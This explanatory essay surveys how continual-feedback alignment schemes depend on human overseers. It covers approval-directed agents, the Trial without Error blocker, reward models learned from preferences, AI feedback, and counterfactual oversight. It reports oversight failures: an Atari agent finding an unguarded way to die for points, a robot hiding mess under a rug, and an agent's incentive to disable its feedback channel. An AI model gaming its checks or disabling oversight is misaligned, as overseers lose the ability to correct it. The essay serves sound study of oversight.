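# What continual-feedback alignment assumed about its human overseers

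## What did continual feedback ask of the people giving it?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want. Much of its early theory assumed that designers give a machine a goal, the machine pursues it very capably, and the outcome depends on whether the designers chose well. Choosing well turned out to be hard, because people want many things at once and contradict themselves, and because a capable machine can do a great deal of harm pursuing a slightly wrong goal.

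Between about 2014 and 2019, several researchers proposed that a system learn from people as it went along, by watching them, asking them questions or collecting their ratings, instead of relying on its designers to get the goal right beforehand. *Continual feedback* means the human judgements that a system collects while it learns and acts. The *overseer* is the person, working alone or with AI helpers, whose judgements train or correct the system.

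Continual feedback meant that designers no longer needed a finished theory of human values, but it gave the overseer more work. For example, an assistant that manages a household's money might pay the bills, move savings around, renew the insurance and make a few investments. Its designers could try to write down everything the family will ever want from its money, or they could have the assistant check with the family as life goes on. Checking makes more work for the family, and how much more depends partly on what the system is trying to learn.

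### Ambitious and narrow value learning

"Learning what I want" can mean at least two things. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later helped develop ways to train AI systems on human ratings, distinguished them in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the wiki Arbital.

*Ambitious value learning* means learning one complete account of human values that could safely guide a system in every future situation. In Christiano's examples, the system could go on pursuing his goals if he died tomorrow, or rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted if humanity disappeared. Over months and years, it might choose subgoals that look nothing like the ones he would have picked. *Narrow value learning* means learning what people want in a particular task or period, and updating as those wants change. For example, the system learns that Christiano wants an appointment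 on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or that he wants to fix one bug without creating others.

A narrow household assistant has on record that the family pays rent on the first of the month and is saving for a kitchen. An ambitious one would also correctly predict how the family would weigh the kitchen against a grandchild's education or a financial product that nobody has invented yet.

Ambitious value learning is very hard to achieve. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, defined it in *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) as learning an explicit utility function (a rule that scores every possible course of events) from human behavior, for the AI to maximize. To ask whether this was possible even in theory, he assumed unlimited computing power and data, including the ability to put a person in any simulated environment, with fake memories, and see what they do. Wei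 Dai replied that even this may not be enough, because someone given different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so there may be no single complete function to find. Shah answered that anyone who believes this has a good reason to give up on the framework of finding the true human utility function.

Narrow learning avoids those problems, but Christiano himself raised an objection to it. A clever enough machine will make much better long-term plans than people do, and people will eventually want to use those plans, but a system that only tracks short-term wishes might never produce them. He thought these wishes cover more than they seem to. People already want to stay in control of their AI systems, to acquire resources and to understand their own wishes better, and a system could pursue all of that with great ingenuity without settling any deep question about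 value. His reply depends on users being available, because the system keeps gathering data and querying them as circumstances change.

### The car without sensors

Shah turned this dependence on people into a general argument in the January 2019 essay *Human-AI Interaction*, part of the online sequence *Value Learning*. The essay uses the example of programming a self-driving car to get from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. In principle, a programmer who knew in advance the weather, the movements of every other car, the friction of every stretch of road and the exact effect of each turn of the wheel could compute all the steering before the car left. In practice, some of those predictions will be slightly off, and the errors compound. A car with sensors can get there with imperfect predictions because it can detect when it has drifted and steer back.

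Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics that studies such systems. Shah noted that, especially for motion tasks, engineers can build feedback controllers that are guaranteed to reach the goal safely even when an adversary pushes against them, as long as the pushes are limited in size. Without sensors, that guarantee is usually lost, because almost any plan fixed in advance will fail under some push.

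A toy calculation (not Shah's own) gives a feel for the gap. Suppose wind and road push the car sideways by at most *w* = 10 centimeters each second. Without sensors the pushes can all add up, so after *t* seconds the car may be *t* × *w* off course, which is 360 meters after an hour. Now give it a sensor, and let it remove a fraction *k* of its offset *x* every second:

*x*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *k*) · *x*(*t*) + push

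A car that starts in the middle of its lane will then never be more than *w*/*k* from the middle. With *k* at one half, that is 20 centimeters. The bound no longer depends on the time *t*, so the car is as safe after a year as after a minute, provided the sensor keeps working.

In Shah's analogy, the sensor is fresh data about what humans want, and the wind is the change in human values and preferences as new technologies and situations arise. Ambitious value learning is like the car without sensors because it has to specify the right behavior in advance for every environment, including ones nobody has thought of. A system with narrow values has learned only what people want for now. If it acts on its own for a long time (Shah suggested thinking of centuries), their wishes will move away from what it learned, so it needs a feedback mechanism for as long as it acts. For example, a household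 assistant that stops asking the family what it wants after the first year may serve them well for a while, but then keep adding money to the kitchen fund after a divorce.

Shah asked that any alignment proposal include some way of taking in information about what people want in radically different circumstances. This mechanism need not be explicit or put a person in direct control. It could arise because checking with people is an effective way of helping them, or the feedback could come from idealized or simulated humans, as long as they go through experiences similar to those of real ones. But he also thought one good way to ensure feedback was to make it explicit, with a system that deliberately collects fresh data from people. In a later survey of the field, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, he counted not having to specify everything perfectly ahead of time as a major benefit of interactive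 approaches.

Shah pointed out a weakness in the analogy. The driver knows that the destination is Los Angeles, but people do not fully know what they want. Their corrections may therefore be wrong, and someone has to look after the process by which they work this out.

### Hugh and Arthur

In December 2014, Christiano's *Approval directed agents* described one design for explicit feedback on single decisions. It has a human overseer, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. For each choice, Arthur estimates the rating *R*(*a*), between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give each available action *a* if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[*R*(*a*)]. This makes Arthur an *approval-directed agent*.

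A goal-directed household assistant might do whatever makes the pension pot as large as possible, while an approval-directed one estimates how the person who keeps the family's accounts would rate each transfer after studying the paperwork for a few hours.

Arthur acts on the ratings Hugh would give, so the real Hugh doesn't have to rate most actions. He can oversee many Arthurs at once and spend his time on other things. The imagined Hugh can think for far longer than a real person could, and can have powerful computers, hindsight and many assistants. He can consider each decision carefully even if Arthur makes billions of small ones a second. All of this depends on Arthur's ability to predict Hugh's ratings. In the version of the design that learns from examples, those predictions are based partly on ratings that the real Hugh enters.

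Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the quality of the decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if they aren't. Christiano accepted this limit because he thought an agent that slightly misread Hugh's approval would probably be useless or lazy, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would work against its user and hide the fact.

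Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners and narrow value learners under the name *Act based agents*, since all of them track the user's short-term preferences. He argued that they would be robust because a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to predict that they would not approve of being killed. If it starts anywhere near the right interpretation of human preferences, he claimed, it will ask the user what to do, refrain from manipulating them, and eventually get to the right place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the alignment field, disagreed. As Christiano reported the objection in the comments on Arbital, a predictor might wrongly generalize that humans approve whatever maximizes some notion of utility, and then do something irreversible because that notion recommends it. Christiano thought this would be a comically bad prediction of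 a human being. They disagreed about how easily a machine would notice that the prediction was bad. If Christiano is right, a system can start with a rough model of people and use the user's answers to correct it, which makes the quality of those answers matter even more.

Researchers still propose versions of this bargain. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner described a method called MONA, which limits how far ahead agents learn to plan for themselves and rewards them for plans that humans understand and judge to be good. In the talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that developers make sufficiently capable systems ask for human approval before any important decision. He called this a leash and conceded that the idea was deeply flawed.

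### What the overseer has to supply

All of these designs depend on a person to observe and report. That person has to be watching (attention), see correctly (competence), report in time (pace) and be there at all (presence). Christiano and Shah discussed some of these requirements but not others.

Continual feedback required overseers to pay attention. If the person who keeps a family's accounts approves every transfer without reading it, the approvals carry no information about whether the money is going to the right place. Christiano's 2014 essay considered an apathetic Hugh who evaluates actions only superficially. Christiano argued that Arthur would then behave lackadaisically rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values, and that the mistake would come to light quickly unless Hugh approved of actions that concealed it. He did not say who would notice. In the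 household, the person who would normally spot sloppy bookkeeping is the one who has stopped reading the statements. In another essay, *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano listed "keeping us sharp" as a reason not to cut human involvement to zero, but he called it a very weak requirement. A person consulted once a century might forget the job, but a few careful reviews a day or a month would be enough. Shah's essay did not include attention among the difficulties it listed. Nine days later, he took up the human side and suggested training overseers to think hard about consequences and keep options open, in the hope that they could relax once the systems had learned to do the same. Neither Christiano nor Shah asked whether people can stay careful through months of judgements that nearly always come out fine.

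Continual feedback required **competence** from the people giving it. A family that cannot tell a sound pension from a well-marketed bad one will approve the bad one, and the assistant will learn to look for more like it. In the toy model, if the sensor misplaces the middle of the lane by up to *e*, the bound on the car's offset grows from *w*/*k* to *w*/*k* + *e*. Steering harder shrinks *w*/*k* but does not reduce *e*.

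Christiano wrote that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, so the users need to be roughly the "intellectual peers" of their AI systems. He thought this less demanding than it sounds, because users need only be close to their systems' level and can get help from other AI systems, an idea he later developed into amplification. Shah also listed the worry that humans may be unable to give feedback on scenarios they can't understand, but he was optimistic that AI tools would help.

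Overseers also needed a less obvious skill, which was knowing how to give a rating. Christiano imagined Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while believing that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the better action and 0 to the other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Now suppose Hugh still gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, but takes off only 0.005 for needless caution. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but waiting now has 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.995, so Arthur waits. (The 0.005 is only an illustration; Christiano gave the principle without a figure.) Arthur's beliefs are the same in both cases, and Hugh knows the truth about the bridge in both, yet his first way of rating would still send Arthur across.

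People had to give feedback often enough to keep up with the system. If a family checks its accounts only on Sundays, an assistant that trades every few seconds can empty their savings on a Tuesday, before anyone corrects it. In the toy model, the bound on error grows in proportion to the time between corrections, so a car that corrects itself once a minute instead of once a second can end up 12 meters out of its lane.

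In the counterfactual-loop essay, Christiano wrote that machines make many decisions quickly, while human time is expensive and human responses are "high-latency", meaning slow to arrive. His remedy was to have the system predict most of the responses. In *Act based agents*, it seemed fine to him if a person took a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI could make in a few seconds. That is reasonable for a decision that can wait, but a system that decides something every five seconds makes about 35,000 decisions in two days, and he did not say what should happen to the ones that nobody can reverse. Shah mentioned speed only when he remarked that human data need not steer the system every few timesteps.

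Continual feedback required someone to remain available to give it. If the overseer dies, falls ill or loses interest, the assistant carries on with outdated wishes. This requirement distinguishes narrow value learning, in which the system keeps asking its user questions, from ambitious value learning, in which the system could continue after the user's death. Shah argued that a system needs feedback for as long as it acts if it is to act well. He allowed that idealized humans might stand in for real ones, but he did not say who would give feedback over centuries, longer than any individual overseer will live. In *Act based agents*, Christiano said that users could delegate the job to people they trust, such as engineers at Google, and that involving actual humans was not a very long-term solution. He expected it to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable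 than at the time of writing.

The system itself can also prevent people from giving feedback. Shah warned that an agent maximizing its current estimate of what humans want has an incentive to disable the channel through which that estimate might change.

### Two kinds of bandwidth

A human overseer can lack "bandwidth" in two senses. One is the *oversight budget*, the human time available for judging a system's behavior. The other is *input bandwidth*, the amount of information an overseer takes in for one judgement.

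William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), a commentary on Christiano's later work, distinguishes between high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers. The high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for each input and can look at as much of it as time allows. The low-bandwidth overseer may see only inputs from a limited set, which in practice could mean a handful of words at a time.

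Suppose the family's account keeper has an oversight budget of one hour a week for the assistant. That hour could go on 120 one-line requests at 30 seconds each, or on reading a single insurance contract from beginning to end. The budget is the same either way, but the input bandwidth is very different. Adding hours does not make up for a narrow view, because a forged invoice and an honest one can produce the same one-line request. But a wider view is a security risk. Saunders explained that Christiano restricted inputs because the things an overseer might read could include a misleading argument or a piece of blackmail that turns the overseer against the job. The more an overseer can take in, the more room there is for such an attack.

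## How much human time does continual feedback take?

Overseers need enough time to make all the judgements a system requires while it learns. Much of the early research on this problem concerned *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earn more of it. A program that learns a video game this way may play for thousands of hours. A computer can supply the reward for the price of the electricity if the reward is the game's score, but if it is a person's opinion, someone has to watch all those hours of play unless the system can learn from far fewer opinions.

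### Scalable oversight in 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called this problem *scalable oversight*: how to ensure that a system behaves safely when it has only limited access to its true objective. In their account, the designers can tell good behavior from bad, for instance by asking a person, but asking costs too much to do often. The system has to extrapolate from a few samples and may do it badly. (Researchers later also used the term for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors.)

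"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the example of a robot that cleans an office. The robot should throw out stray candy wrappers but put aside stray cellphones. It could ask people whether they have lost anything, but not about every object on the floor. The real measure of its work is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours looking at the result in detail. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot cleans the office 10,000 times while it learns, and that someone inspects each result for two hours. That would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

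Designers therefore use signals that take less time to check, such as whether the user seems happy when they walk in or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under a rug does well on both. A thorough inspection might have found the hidden mess and any damage the robot did while cleaning.

Amodei and colleagues proposed *semi-supervised reinforcement learning* as a framework for the problem. The system sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes (complete attempts at the task), but is judged on its performance in all of them. In the random version, it sees the reward on randomly chosen episodes. This resembles counterfactual oversight, in which a system consults a human on a small random share of its decisions. In the active version, the system requests the reward for the episodes where seeing it would teach it most.

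The simplest way to handle rare rewards is to ignore the episodes without one, but this makes learning very slow. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a system could do almost as well as if it saw every reward, by finding signals that are easy to collect, using them to predict the reward that takes more human time, and learning when to trust them. After a few detailed inspections, a cleaning robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspector's verdict. Later it might learn that visible dirt predicts the user's answer. They also thought this would discourage the robot from hiding a mess under the rug, because the user's reaction would then no longer predict the real reward, but that argument works only if the inspector looks under the rug.

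The paper suggested experiments but did not run them. The simplest was to train a program to balance a pole on a cart, showing it the reward on only a random 10% of episodes, and see whether it learned nearly as quickly as usual. For the imaginary office, 10% would still mean 2,000 hours of inspections, or a year of full-time work for one person.

Amodei and colleagues also considered having a person check risky actions before the system takes them. They expected this to be difficult too, because a learning system may try too many actions, or try them too fast, for a person to judge.

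### Blocking every catastrophe

A year later, in *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried that kind of checking on three Atari games. They wanted an agent to learn without causing a single catastrophe, even at the start of training. A catastrophe is an action that the overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot achieve this, because an agent that starts with no knowledge learns what to avoid by doing it.

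In their setup, a person sits between the agent and the game. The person either allows each action the agent proposes or substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty for each blocked action. The software records every situation, the proposed action and the person's decision. After about four and a half hours the person stops, and the researchers use the records to train a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then oversees the agent for another 12 to 24 hours of play. Two of the researchers served as the human overseers, with the game slowed down so they could keep up.

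A character's death in an Atari game does no real harm, so the researchers had to designate certain events as catastrophes. They chose moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. An overseer could prevent all of these at the last moment, and so didn't need to be good at the games. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

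With oversight, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents other than the one it had learned from, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, but did not reach the goal of zero.

The Road Runner result had been much worse at first. Agents in that game can learn to die at a precise moment that makes them repeat part of the first level, where they earn more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked different from the others, which is presumably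 why the Blocker didn't stop it, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent tries actions at random and repeats those that earn points, so it will tend to find gaps in the oversight even without any intent to deceive.

The researchers then spent 20 minutes finding and correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, and trained the Blocker again. The death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Wrong labels, whether from lapses of attention or some other cause, had been responsible for most of the deaths.

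Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the agent could do without a Blocker after the human phase. They gave some agents large penalties for catastrophes but left them unblocked after that phase, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. The human's work could therefore end after an afternoon only because the Blocker kept running. In Pong, the unblocked agents failed because they forgot what they had learned. Once an agent had learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, it no longer received the penalty, and as it went on learning other things, its probability of taking a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

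### The cost of waiting for rare mistakes

Four and a half hours is a small price for a safe agent. To find out whether it would stay small, Saunders and colleagues wrote the overseer's total time *C* as a product:

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

Here *t* is the time a person takes to judge one observation, *ρ* is the ratio of all observations to catastrophes, and *N* is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120:

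*C* = 0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s, or about 4.4 hours

The ratio of 166 was low because a fresh agent blunders into the forbidden zone all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, the ratio rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the sum would have been:

*C* = 0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s, or about 110 days

That is 110 days of nonstop work, or about 330 eight-hour days, to train a classifier on the rule that a paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen.

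Under the formula, a better-behaved agent takes more human time to oversee. At a ratio of 100,000, the overseer would see one catastrophe in about 22 hours of watching. Judging faster helps only to a point, because Saunders and colleagues took a tenth of a second as the least time a person needs for one observation, and even at that speed the oversight would take two weeks of continuous work. Outside games, the overseer often cannot make events happen faster. If a household assistant makes 100 payments a month and one payment in 100,000 is disastrous, the family will wait about 83 years for its first example.

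Some catastrophes also take an agent a long time to reach. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off a ledge, and agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge. Watching that many frames would take a person at least a year. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their implementation would not scale to other Atari games, let alone to anything more varied.

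They suggested reducing *N* with a classifier that learns from fewer examples, and reducing *ρ* with an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. Faster-learning agents could also help, but they might increase the human time needed by learning to avoid catastrophes before the Blocker had enough examples to learn from. They also suggested calling the person only when the agent approaches danger or unfamiliar territory. This would save a great deal of time, but the program that decides when to call would have to catch every new kind of catastrophe, which is nearly the same problem the Blocker had in Road Runner.

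### Learning from two-second clips

If a few mistakes are acceptable, the overseer can skip reviewing most of what the agent does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach tasks that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or define. They thought using a person's feedback directly as the reward would take far too much human time, because their agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

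Their solution was to train a *reward model*, a neural network that learns from a person's judgements and scores the agent's behavior in the person's place. Three processes run side by side. The agent acts and learns to earn high scores from the reward model. The software picks pairs of video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and a person marks one as better, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them. The reward model keeps adjusting to fit the answers.

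To turn scores into predictions about the person, add up the reward model's scores for all the moments in each clip, and call the totals *S*₁ and *S*₂. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is:

*P* = exp(*S*₁) / (exp(*S*₁) + exp(*S*₂))

Equal totals give a probability of one half, and totals of 2 and 1 give about 0.73. The Elo chess rating system uses the same idea to convert a difference in points into a chance of winning. Training changes the scores so that these probabilities fit the choices the person made.

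Christiano and colleagues also assumed in their model that the person had a 10% chance of answering at random, however easy the question. This lowers a predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71, and caps the predicted chance that the person picks the better clip at 95%. The assumption allows for a rater who sometimes makes mistakes, but not for one who consistently prefers the wrong thing, because the reward model will learn that preference.

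Most of the raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Training took about 700 comparisons per simulated robot task and 5,500 per Atari game, or between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

With that much feedback, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the games were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback produced better play than the game's own score, because the raters gave credit for any progress toward passing other cars. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

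"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimated that five hours of labor at the US minimum wage cost about $36, compared with about $25 for a day of computing. Because these costs were so close, the paper saw diminishing returns in reducing human time further.

Even a rater who never makes a mistake has to keep comparing clips while the agent changes. Christiano and colleagues tested whether all the comparing could be done at the start by training some reward models only on clips from early in training. In Pong, the resulting agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and so kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same movements. The clips showed only the agent's unskilled early play, so they taught the reward model only part of what mattered. As the agent improved, it reached situations that no comparison had covered. The rater in this test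 was a program that knew the true reward, so human error cannot explain the failure.

The researchers' schedule halved the rate of human comparisons each time the length of training doubled. If the second hour of training takes 500 comparisons, then hours three and four together take another 500, and so do hours five to eight. The total grows slowly but has no upper limit.

### What a short clip leaves out

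A clip is about long enough to show a backflip, but many mistakes take longer to play out. Saunders and colleagues noted that when an agent loses a point in Pong, it may have made the critical error hundreds of frames earlier. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, so a two-second clip holds only 120 frames. A rater may therefore see the ball go past without seeing the mistake that let it through.

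Reinforcement learning can make up for some of this. If raters reliably dislike clips in which the agent loses a point, the reward model will give those moments a low score, and the agent can learn which earlier moves led to them. The rater only has to recognize the bad outcome, but that outcome must be visible in some clip, unlike a mess hidden under a rug, and must look bad to someone who has seen nothing else.

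The standard reward for the robot tasks penalizes large torques, which strain the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because raters could not directly see torques in the video. This was a sensible way to make the comparison fair, but on a real robot, large torques would still wear out the motors.

The researchers found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. They also found that very short clips wasted time because raters needed a while just to understand the situation, so they chose the shortest length at which raters spent most of their time judging. Even so, they suspected that training on Qbert had gone badly because its clips were confusing.

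This limits what we can conclude from the "less than 1%" figure. The method greatly reduced the number of judgements, but each one was quick because the tasks were easy to judge. A family could spot in a few seconds which of two payments went to the wrong electricity company, but it could not compare two pension plans that quickly. If each of the 5,500 comparisons had taken two hours, like the imaginary office inspections, the five hours of human time would have become 11,000, or more than five years of full-time work.

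### Replacing human judgements with AI ones

Developers later used human comparisons to train language models, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This typically took tens of thousands of judgements or more, and the obvious next way to save human time was to have a model do the judging. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this for one part of the job, teaching an assistant to be harmless. They wrote a constitution of 16 principles to replace human labels for harm. A model first criticized and rewrote its own answers to provocative prompts using these principles, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. The retrained model then produced pairs of answers, and another model chose the less harmful answer in each pair according to a principle picked at random. The researchers used those choices to train the reward model.

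The AI judge supplied 182,831 comparisons, which would have taken a person about 3,000 hours at a minute each. People still did a lot of work. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and crowdworkers compared the finished assistants. Someone also had to notice when training went too far and the assistant started adding phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies. The researchers responded by rewriting some of the principles. In the longer term, Bai and colleagues aimed to make human supervision as effective as possible, using less of it but improving its quality. They warned that more automation could obscure how decisions get made.

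AI labels are attractive because they are much cheaper than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67, excluding the cost of training the human raters or setting up the AI ones. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), put the cost of a human preference at a dollar or more and that of an AI preference at under a cent.

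AI labels are useful only if they agree with human ones. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers an answer with the probability that an AI does. It then matters how well the two match and how the mismatches affect the model that learns from them. An AI judge can be wrong just as the cleaning robot's check for visible dirt was, and finding its errors still takes some human time. Developers can avoid preferences altogether for tasks with answers that a program can check, such as many mathematics problems, but that does not help with other tasks.

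Developers still train models on human feedback, and the feedback still has to be fresh. Lambert advises them to collect comparisons on answers from the model they are training, or from a closely related one, because models differ in how they write. Under a typical contract, a data company delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks, and developers may have to book the raters weeks ahead. The feedback is continual in that it comes in rounds, but developers have a good deal of purchasing and scheduling to do between them.

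### When the work outgrows its reviewers

Besides overseeing a system's training, people may want to check what it produces once it is in use, and that work grows with the system's output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of *pull requests* they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it goes in.

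By April 2026 the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and output per developer had roughly doubled. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. Over the study, the company's way of reviewing changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
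|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares and the growth in volume imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds. The number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers' extra work was mostly approving pull requests without comment. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

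Thorough review did not get faster either. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell because more changes skipped this kind of review.

This is good evidence that review capacity can fall behind AI output within a year, even at a company that pays for all the AI tools its developers want. It is much weaker evidence about whether the lost review mattered. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. stopped short of concluding that much of the human review had been unnecessary, because these measures miss many defects, outages and code that slowly becomes harder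 to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality, but it could still have declined gradually.

The study also counted reviews rather than time spent reading carefully, so a silent approval might have followed an hour's study or a glance. It covered a single company with an unusually strong push toward AI, where the reviewers were checking a product, not training a model. The study is still relevant to continual feedback because the reviewers, like any other overseers, had limited time, and their work grew faster than the company could add people. He and colleagues advised companies to set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside their targets for output, to decide in advance which changes may go through without a human, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

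## Must the overseer be present for as long as the system runs?

Shah argued that a system needs feedback for as long as it acts. For a household assistant that might be 30 years, and few families want to keep approving transfers for that long. Christiano thought that a person could review a tiny, random share of the decisions and the system could predict that person's judgments on the rest.

### A human in the counterfactual loop

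People often discuss three ways to run a machine that trades assets or operates heavy equipment. A fully autonomous machine runs without supervision. With a human in the loop, the machine does what a person tells it. With a human *on* the loop, a person watches and may override the machine. In the Arbital essay *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano added a fourth, which he also called *counterfactual oversight*. The machine consults a person about very few decisions, but makes every decision the way it predicts that person would have wanted.

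Suppose the household assistant is considering moving $500 from savings into a bond fund. It flips a biased coin, which in Christiano's example comes up heads once in 100,000 flips on average. On heads, it sends the decision and the relevant context to the family's account keeper, who can spend an hour on it and may answer long after the money has moved. On tails, it sends nothing. Either way, the assistant predicts what the account keeper would eventually say if the coin came up heads, and treats that prediction as the real answer.

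So even when the coin lands heads, the human's answer may come too late to affect the decision it is about. The answer gives the predictor something real to predict and to learn from afterwards, so the human can be slow, and a group could even deliberate over the answer. Christiano mentioned a democracy in the loop as an extreme case.

He thought human judgement mattered most where designers can't write down everything they care about. A sensible-sounding rule such as "buy any asset that will probably be worth more tomorrow" fails when the asset is frozen or buying it causes a legal or ethical problem. A good predictor of human judgement would account for such exceptions without anyone having listed them.

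Christiano wanted the probability of a consultation never to reach zero, both to keep the human in practice, which he thought would take very little consultation, and to provide training data. A sophisticated system might need only a few direct observations, because it can draw on other things it knows about people. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them, without seeing many examples of dropped boxes. A weak system might have to consult its overseer regularly, though many similar systems could share the answers.

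Christiano did not think the human's presence was necessary in principle. If a predictor could handle more distant hypotheticals, developers might ask it what Bob would say if they had trained him to oversee it. But Christiano made the more conservative assumption that someone has to actually run the experiment occasionally.

The design replaces the overseer's constant presence with a prediction, so its reliability depends on the predictor. If the predictor understands people very well, any failure comes from either a rare prediction error or a mistake the human would have made too. A weak predictor may let through errors that a human would have caught. Christiano suggested testing predictors in some cases by recording the circumstances of a decision, having people think about it at length, and checking whether the machine or a person better predicts their conclusion. The machine might predict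 better when the person has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure.

### Why the coin has to be unpredictable

Christiano defended random sampling in another Arbital essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers normally collect and label examples, train a system on them, and release it. The world may then change, or the system may turn out to have learned a pattern that held only in the examples. The Pong agents that kept up endless volleys had a similar problem because their reward models had learned only from early play.

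Under counterfactual oversight, the system keeps learning after its release from a random subset of its real decisions. In this version of the design, a coin flip after each decision determines whether people review it. (In the other essay the flip comes first, but the argument requires only that the system can't predict the result.) Any decision might become training data, so there can be no noticeable difference between the decisions people review and the ones they don't. A system that behaves well on the reviewed decisions must therefore behave well on the others too.

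Christiano thought this was overkill in most cases. He would have been surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick their training examples. He wanted to know whether ordinary training on labeled data would break down for very powerful systems, and a solution that added fairly little overhead and worked even in extreme cases suggested that it wouldn't.

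The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* restated the argument for oracles (systems that answer questions) and listed problems that the argument leaves open. A system that never stops learning can eventually adjust when the world changes, but until then it might perform very badly, "possibly in a malign way". An imperfect imitation of a human might also behave like a person with non-human values.

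The post also required that the system's output not influence the answer that people later compare it with. In an example from the comments, an oracle that everyone trusts predicts that a company's shares will fall by the end of the day, and the shares fall because everyone believes the prediction. An account keeper who reviews a transfer a month later could have a similar problem if the assistant's reports have shaped their opinion of the bond fund.

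### Rare mistakes and low stakes

Suppose a company runs assistants for many families, and together the assistants make a million decisions a day. If the company randomly selects 0.001% of those decisions for review, it reviews about ten a day. At half an hour each, that is about five hours of work, which one person can do in a day.

Suppose the assistants pay a bill twice in one of every 10,000 decisions. That makes 100 double payments a day, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being reviewed. The reviewer will see one about every 1,000 days, after roughly 100,000 double payments. To see one a day, the company would need to review 1% of all decisions, which would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight-hour shifts. Even then, one example may not be enough to learn from, since the trained blocker in Pong needed 120.

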